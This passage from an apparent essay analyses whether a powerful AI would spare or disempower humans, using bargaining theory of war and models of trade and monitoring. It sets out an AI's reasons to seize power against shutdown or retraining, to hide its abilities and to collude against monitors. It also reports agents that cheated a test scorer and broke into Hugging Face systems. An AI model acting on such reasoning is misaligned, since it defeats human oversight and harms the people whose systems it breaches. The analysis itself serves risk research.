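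His comparison is with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are just violent enough to kill half the passengers. The analogy is rather weak for humanity because people, unlike passengers in a single crash, are spread across several continents, and some could survive a disaster that killed most of the others. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, though an AI powerful enough to defeat us might also be able to restrain us without killing us. Carl Shulman argues in the comments on Soares's essay that several superintelligent guards for each person would use far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

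Levin also doubts that a dangerous AI would calculate the value of future galaxies at all. He says that when current models defy people, they are often confused or acting out a malicious character. An AI like that might kill us even if it lost by doing so. If so, we would have little protection even though sparing us would use few resources.

### Keeping our lives, our planet or our power

Even an AI that preserved every human might not preserve our bodies. The way to preserve us with the fewest resources would be to scan our brains and run them as computer programs, called uploads. Greenblatt thinks this might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources or less. He counts uploading as death unless the person consents or would accept it on reflection. Soares thinks most people would regard the destruction of their bodies as death, even if a copy of their brain later ran somewhere else.

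Keeping people physically alive would take more of the AI's resources, though still very little. The AI could put everyone in shelters and boil the oceans outside. Preserving Earth itself would take even more, because the AI would have to limit its industry here or move it into space, but Greenblatt still expects this to use less than a billionth of its resources. An AI that cared just enough about us to build the shelters would not preserve the oceans.

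None of these outcomes would leave humans in power. Greenblatt's estimates all assume that an AI has already taken over. Shulman thinks an AI could give humans a small share of its resources with little loss to itself, and without confining us to the Solar System or to primitive technology. We might be very rich by today's standards, but we would keep our wealth only as long as the AI allowed it.

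If the AI left us in control of the whole future, it could lose almost everything it wanted. Humans could then decide what happened to the galaxies it wanted, so g in the formula above might be close to 1 instead of a billionth. The AI would leave us in control only if it valued our freedom to decide nearly as much as all its other goals combined.

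## Reasons for takeover that do not depend on scarce matter

Even if an AI could have as much matter as it wanted, it might still want power over humans, because we could switch it off, retrain it or build another AI to compete with it. It might also want the final say over questions that only one party can decide, or control of the chip factories that exist only on Earth. Argument B's fourth premise, that an AI would have no other reason to take power from us, is true only if an AI would have no such motives.

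### Humans as a threat

An AI that expects humans to stop it has a reason to stop them first:

1. Humans can switch the AI off, change its goals by retraining it, or build a rival with different goals.
2. Any of these would make its present goal harder to achieve.
3. Taking power would protect it better than anything else it could do.
4. Therefore it has a reason to take power.

An AI with a plan that takes centuries would care about the risk of being shut down, however much matter it had. If there is a 1% chance each year that humans will shut it down, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

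Whether an AI attempted a takeover would depend on its chances of success. If failure would mean its destruction, and it thinks it has a 90% chance of achieving its goal with humans in charge, it should attempt a takeover only if it is more than 90% likely to win. If it thinks it has only a 10% chance with humans in charge, an 11% chance of winning would be enough. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that takeover would be very easy, by many different routes. Without that assumption, the AI's choice is much harder.

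The third premise is the weakest. A strong AI could protect itself with little effort by keeping copies where humans couldn't reach them, such as on small asteroids, and we could go on running Earth. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, similarly argues that as humans become weaker compared with AIs, we become easier to defeat but there is less reason to defeat us.

Hidden copies would protect an AI from being switched off, but not from a rival. Humans who kept their freedom might build a new AI with other goals and help it grow. To prevent this, the first AI would have to watch every large data centre and chip factory, and be able to close them. That is much closer to a takeover, even if it left us free in most other ways. Also, only a strong AI could protect itself with few resources. An AI would have the strongest motive to strike first while it could defeat us but had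 no other way to make itself safe.

### Only one party can have the final say

If two parties want the same asteroid, one of them can usually take a similar one instead, but more matter doesn't settle a conflict over control. If humans want a veto over the building of new AIs and an AI wants them not to have one, one side has to lose.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that in a very rich economy, an AI might find it easy to satisfy humans who cared only about consumption. But if humans also value being able to correct the AI, they will be worse off than before unless it cares about them enough to accept correction.

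The best objection is that control is easier to divide than it seems. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) considers disputes that appear to allow no compromise, such as which prince should take the Spanish throne, the quarrel that set off the Franco-Prussian War. In principle, the two candidates could have taken turns, or one side could have paid the other. In practice, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Similarly, humans could govern Earth while an AI governed the asteroid belt.

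Even tossing a coin for control could be better for both sides than fighting over it. Suppose control is worth 100 units to each side, and in a war each would have an even chance of winning but would lose 20 units whatever the outcome. Each side can then expect 30 units from war and 50 from the toss. Powell (2006) likewise finds that there are bargains both sides prefer to war even when they can't divide the thing they want.

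But the loser of the toss gets nothing and could still expect 30 units from starting a war, so the toss works only if something forces the loser to accept the result. Dividing control by territory has the same weakness, because it lasts only until one side becomes strong enough to overrule the other.

### Early dependence on human industry

An AI that wanted to expand would first need chip factories, power stations and launch sites, all of which humans control. The asteroid belt has plenty of metal but none of these facilities. Since the first years of rapid growth would happen mostly on Earth, an AI could have a strong reason to seize particular facilities there even if it cared very little about matter in general.

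Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. But humans could unplug those computers, so AIs that turned against us would need property of their own, safe from shutdown, where they could run servers and build robots. They might persuade human allies to rent it for them. The essay sets aside the question of whether AIs would want to do any of this.

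Dependence also gives an AI a reason to keep the peace, and Mohseni's model shows how far this protects us. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help, and x the share of all resources that it leaves to humans. Cooperation gives the AI 1 − x of its full output, and going without us gives it θ. If it doesn't care about us, it will cooperate only if

x ≤ 1 − θ

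An AI that could produce 40% of its output alone would let us keep up to 60% of the resources, while one that could produce 99% alone would let us keep at most 1%.

If better technology made resources 100 times as productive for humans, we would need only 1% of them to live as well as we did before AI. Trade could then protect our standard of living until the AI was 99% independent, as long as that 1% also kept human workers and institutions going. But once the AI was fully independent, it would lose something by leaving us any share. Similarly, mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, have survived inside other cells for a very long time, but the microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its own after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done.

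An AI's dependence on humans would protect some of them much better than others. If an AI could buy electricity from any of ten countries, the countries would compete to supply it, and in Mohseni's model each would get no more than it would without a deal. A country with the only factory for an essential chip could demand far more, but it wouldn't have to share the benefits with anyone else.

### Why parties with plenty can still fight

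While the AI still depended on humans, cooperation would be worthwhile for it, but it would also have a reason to become independent. Fearon's theory of war explains why this combination is dangerous.

He starts by asking why rational states don't always make a deal, since war destroys things that both sides could have shared. Suppose two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

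More generally, let p be the chance that side A wins, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to sides A and B as fractions of the prize. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace when A's share is between

p − c_A and p + c_B

There is always room for a deal, because war always costs something. This is true whether the prize is small or enormous.

The two sides could miss the deal if they disagree about who would win. If each felt certain of victory, each would demand at least $80 of the $100. Talking might not settle the disagreement, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans. In *Will AI and humanity go to war*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's approach to AI and argues that such failures are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. In Mohseni's model, even an AI that cares about us may hide its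 abilities if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable.

Fearon's other main explanation applies even when everyone knows the odds. Suppose humans and an AI have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year. A war costs each side $20, and the winner takes everything from then on. The AI has a 20% chance of winning a war this year, but would have a 90% chance next year.

If humans wait until next year, they can expect 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −$10 from fighting. They would rather accept nothing, so the AI can demand the whole $100. To keep the peace now, the AI can offer them at most this year's $100. But if humans attack this year, they can expect 0.8 × 200 − 20 = $140.

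| | Humans get | The AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | $140 | $20 |
| Peace, with no way to enforce promises | at most $100 | at least $100 |
| Peace, with humans guaranteed $45 next year | $145 | $55 |

Both sides would prefer the last row to war. But nothing would make the AI hand over the $45 next year, and humans know this, so they attack. Expecting the AI to use its stronger position is enough reason for them to attack, even if they don't think it is malicious or will ever attack them.

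Multiplying every sum in the example by a billion wouldn't prevent the war, because humans would still do better by attacking. Abundance prevents it only if the parties' wants are limited. If neither side had any use for more than $50 a year, an even split would give humans everything they wanted in both years, worth $100 to them. War would be worth only 0.8 × 100 − 20 = $60, so they would have no reason to attack.

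Plenty of matter in space could even make the problem worse. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war, and an AI with access to asteroids could keep growing long after industry on Earth had reached its limits. If its industry started at 1% of ours and doubled every year while ours stayed the same, it would overtake us within seven years and be 100 times as large within 14. Larger potential gains in space would give humans more reason to stop the AI early.

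In the example humans start the war, but an AI that saw this coming might attack first. Suppose that in a dispute over $100, whoever attacks by surprise has a 75% chance of winning. After subtracting the $20 cost of fighting, each side could expect $55 from a surprise attack, and no split of $100 gives both sides that much. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself, since even in July 1914 leaders didn't reason this way. He thinks it more often leaves less room for a deal, which makes other problems more dangerous.

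Fearon's account of the Winter War of 1939 illustrates how little abundance can matter. The Soviet Union was already the largest country on Earth, but Stalin wanted some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant to give them up, partly because they couldn't trust him not to use them to demand more. Fearon thinks this may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Like those islands, a chip factory is a very small part of the world's resources, but controlling one could change what an AI is able to demand later.

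Humans could also halt AI development instead of attacking. In Mohseni's model, they halt when they expect to be worse off later, even if continuing could have benefited both sides. A binding promise by the AI would avoid this loss, but the AI might one day outwit whoever enforced it. Mohseni therefore recommends making such commitments while humans still have bargaining power.

### Rival AIs

AIs might also be unable to trust one another's promises. Suppose two equal AIs each double their industry every year, and one adds 10% to its industry by seizing human factories. As long as both keep growing at the same rate, it will stay 10% ahead, a lead equal to about 50 days of growth. An AI that would otherwise have waited for the asteroids might therefore take what is nearby because it expects its rival to do so.

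This argument assumes that seizing human property would be safe. Other AIs might punish the one that did it, either because they cared about humans or because they feared for their own property. In another part of Mohseni's model, AIs that keep more resources spread faster. AIs that care about us leave us a share x of their resources, while others leave us nothing. If monitors catch a fraction q of these selfish AIs and confiscate a fraction σ of what they own, the selfish ones spread when

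σ × q < x

For example, if caring AIs leave us 5% of their resources and monitors catch half of the selfish ones, the penalty has to be at least 10%. If the Solar System were so rich that AIs needed to leave us only a billionth, a penalty of two billionths would be enough. Abundance is an advantage here because such a small sacrifice is easy to enforce.

But if the monitors are AIs too, some of them may be selfish and let other selfish AIs go unpunished. Suppose the penalty is 20%, caring AIs leave us 5%, and monitors would catch half of the selfish AIs if every monitor were honest. Selfish AIs then die out if they start as less than half of the population, and replace the caring AIs if they start as more than half.

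### The case for trade

Barnett thinks that AIs would usually do better by trading with humans than by fighting them. They could become extremely rich by selling their work, while a plot to seize power could fail and end in their destruction. Plots also need allies, who may reveal them. If a plan has 20 conspirators and each is 5% likely to reveal it, the chance that somebody does is 64%. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* cites Fearon for the similar view that war is usually more wasteful than trade when both sides are well informed and can negotiate. Fearon also shows that the two sides may still fight if they can't enforce the deal.

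According to Barnett, AIs would also have reasons to protect human property. If they robbed us because our work was no longer worth much, each might fear being robbed in turn when a newer model made it obsolete. He compares this with our reluctance to rob people over 80. But most of us expect to grow old, whereas no AI will ever become human. AIs could agree to respect each other's property without respecting ours, as humans have often denied rights to outsiders while keeping strict laws among themselves.

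The economist Garett Jones has suggested that very powerful groups already trade with much weaker ones instead of destroying them. *AGI and war* replies that they do so because human work still accounts for most of the value of production, so an attacker who kills the workers destroys most of what the attack could have gained. If machines did the work, killing humans would destroy much less of that value.

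Mohseni reports that Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose giving AIs legal rights to make contracts and own property, to make peaceful trade more likely. Humans and AIs could then trade repeatedly and both benefit. An AI that could keep what it earned would have something to lose by breaking the rules.

This would work only while future trade was worth more to the AI than what it could seize. Suppose trade brings it 10 units a year and it discounts the future by 5% a year. Future trade is then worth 200 units, so the AI wouldn't give it up to seize property worth 150. If it later needed us less and trade brought only 5 units a year, future trade would be worth 100, and the AI would do better to seize our property. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs for this reason, since such AIs might need nothing from humans and run no risk by attacking us. Their proposal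 is therefore most useful while AIs still depend on us.

Even successful trade might not leave humans with much power. AIs could buy most of the economy, leaving humans richer but with less influence over the future. If people freely agreed to every sale, this wouldn't be a takeover in the usual sense, because nobody would have seized anything. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that humans could also lose influence gradually by handing over more and more decisions. They count this as permanent disempowerment only if humans have no realistic way to regain that influence.

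### Whether an AI could trust its own helpers

The economist Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, offers a different reason for optimism. An AI seeking power might need help from other AIs, and it could have as much trouble controlling them as we have controlling it. His argument uses an AI that wants to make paperclips:

1. The AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals.
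2. To gain power over humans, it would need an AI that specialises in gaining power.
3. That AI would become stronger than the paperclip maker, and would use resources for its own goal.
4. The paperclip maker would lose the materials it needed for paperclips.
5. Therefore it leaves the power-seeking AI switched off and gets its resources through trade.

In Gans's model, a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without losing anything itself. The paperclip maker can still safely switch on an AI that does research, because that AI doesn't gain power over others and would have the same reason not to create an AI that did. An AI that might otherwise build an unstoppable maximiser, as Yudkowsky fears, would then have a good reason not to.

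The first premise is doubtful. Gans admits that his conclusion fails if an AI can become more capable while keeping its original goals. An AI might also make copies of itself that wanted the same paperclips, and these copies would have much less reason to fight over materials. Developers can already copy a model exactly, though copies that learn different things might develop different goals.

An AI that felt threatened might also switch on a powerful helper that it did not fully trust. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that humans will shut it down, and that the helper could remove this danger but has a 20% chance of betraying it. Switching on the helper would be the better bet. Gans's argument is therefore most reassuring about an AI that has little to fear from humans.

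### What agents wanted in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and in a summary with the same title by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

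In their written reasoning, agents most often said they wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. Others wanted answers to particular tasks. None of these agents had any use for extra matter, which supports the view that an AI could do serious harm for other reasons. The message board also shows that many agents can work together against the rules without anyone telling them to.

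The incident is weak evidence that AIs want to take over. The test was about breaking into software, which made hacking a more obvious thing to try. Greenblatt reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scoring, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to keep running. Nearly all the records came from a single week, and the reasons an agent writes down may not be what causes its behaviour.

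Some agents tried to obtain shared infrastructure or login credentials. Those are resources of a kind, but they are more like the chip factories an early AI would need than like asteroids, because people already control them and access matters more than quantity.
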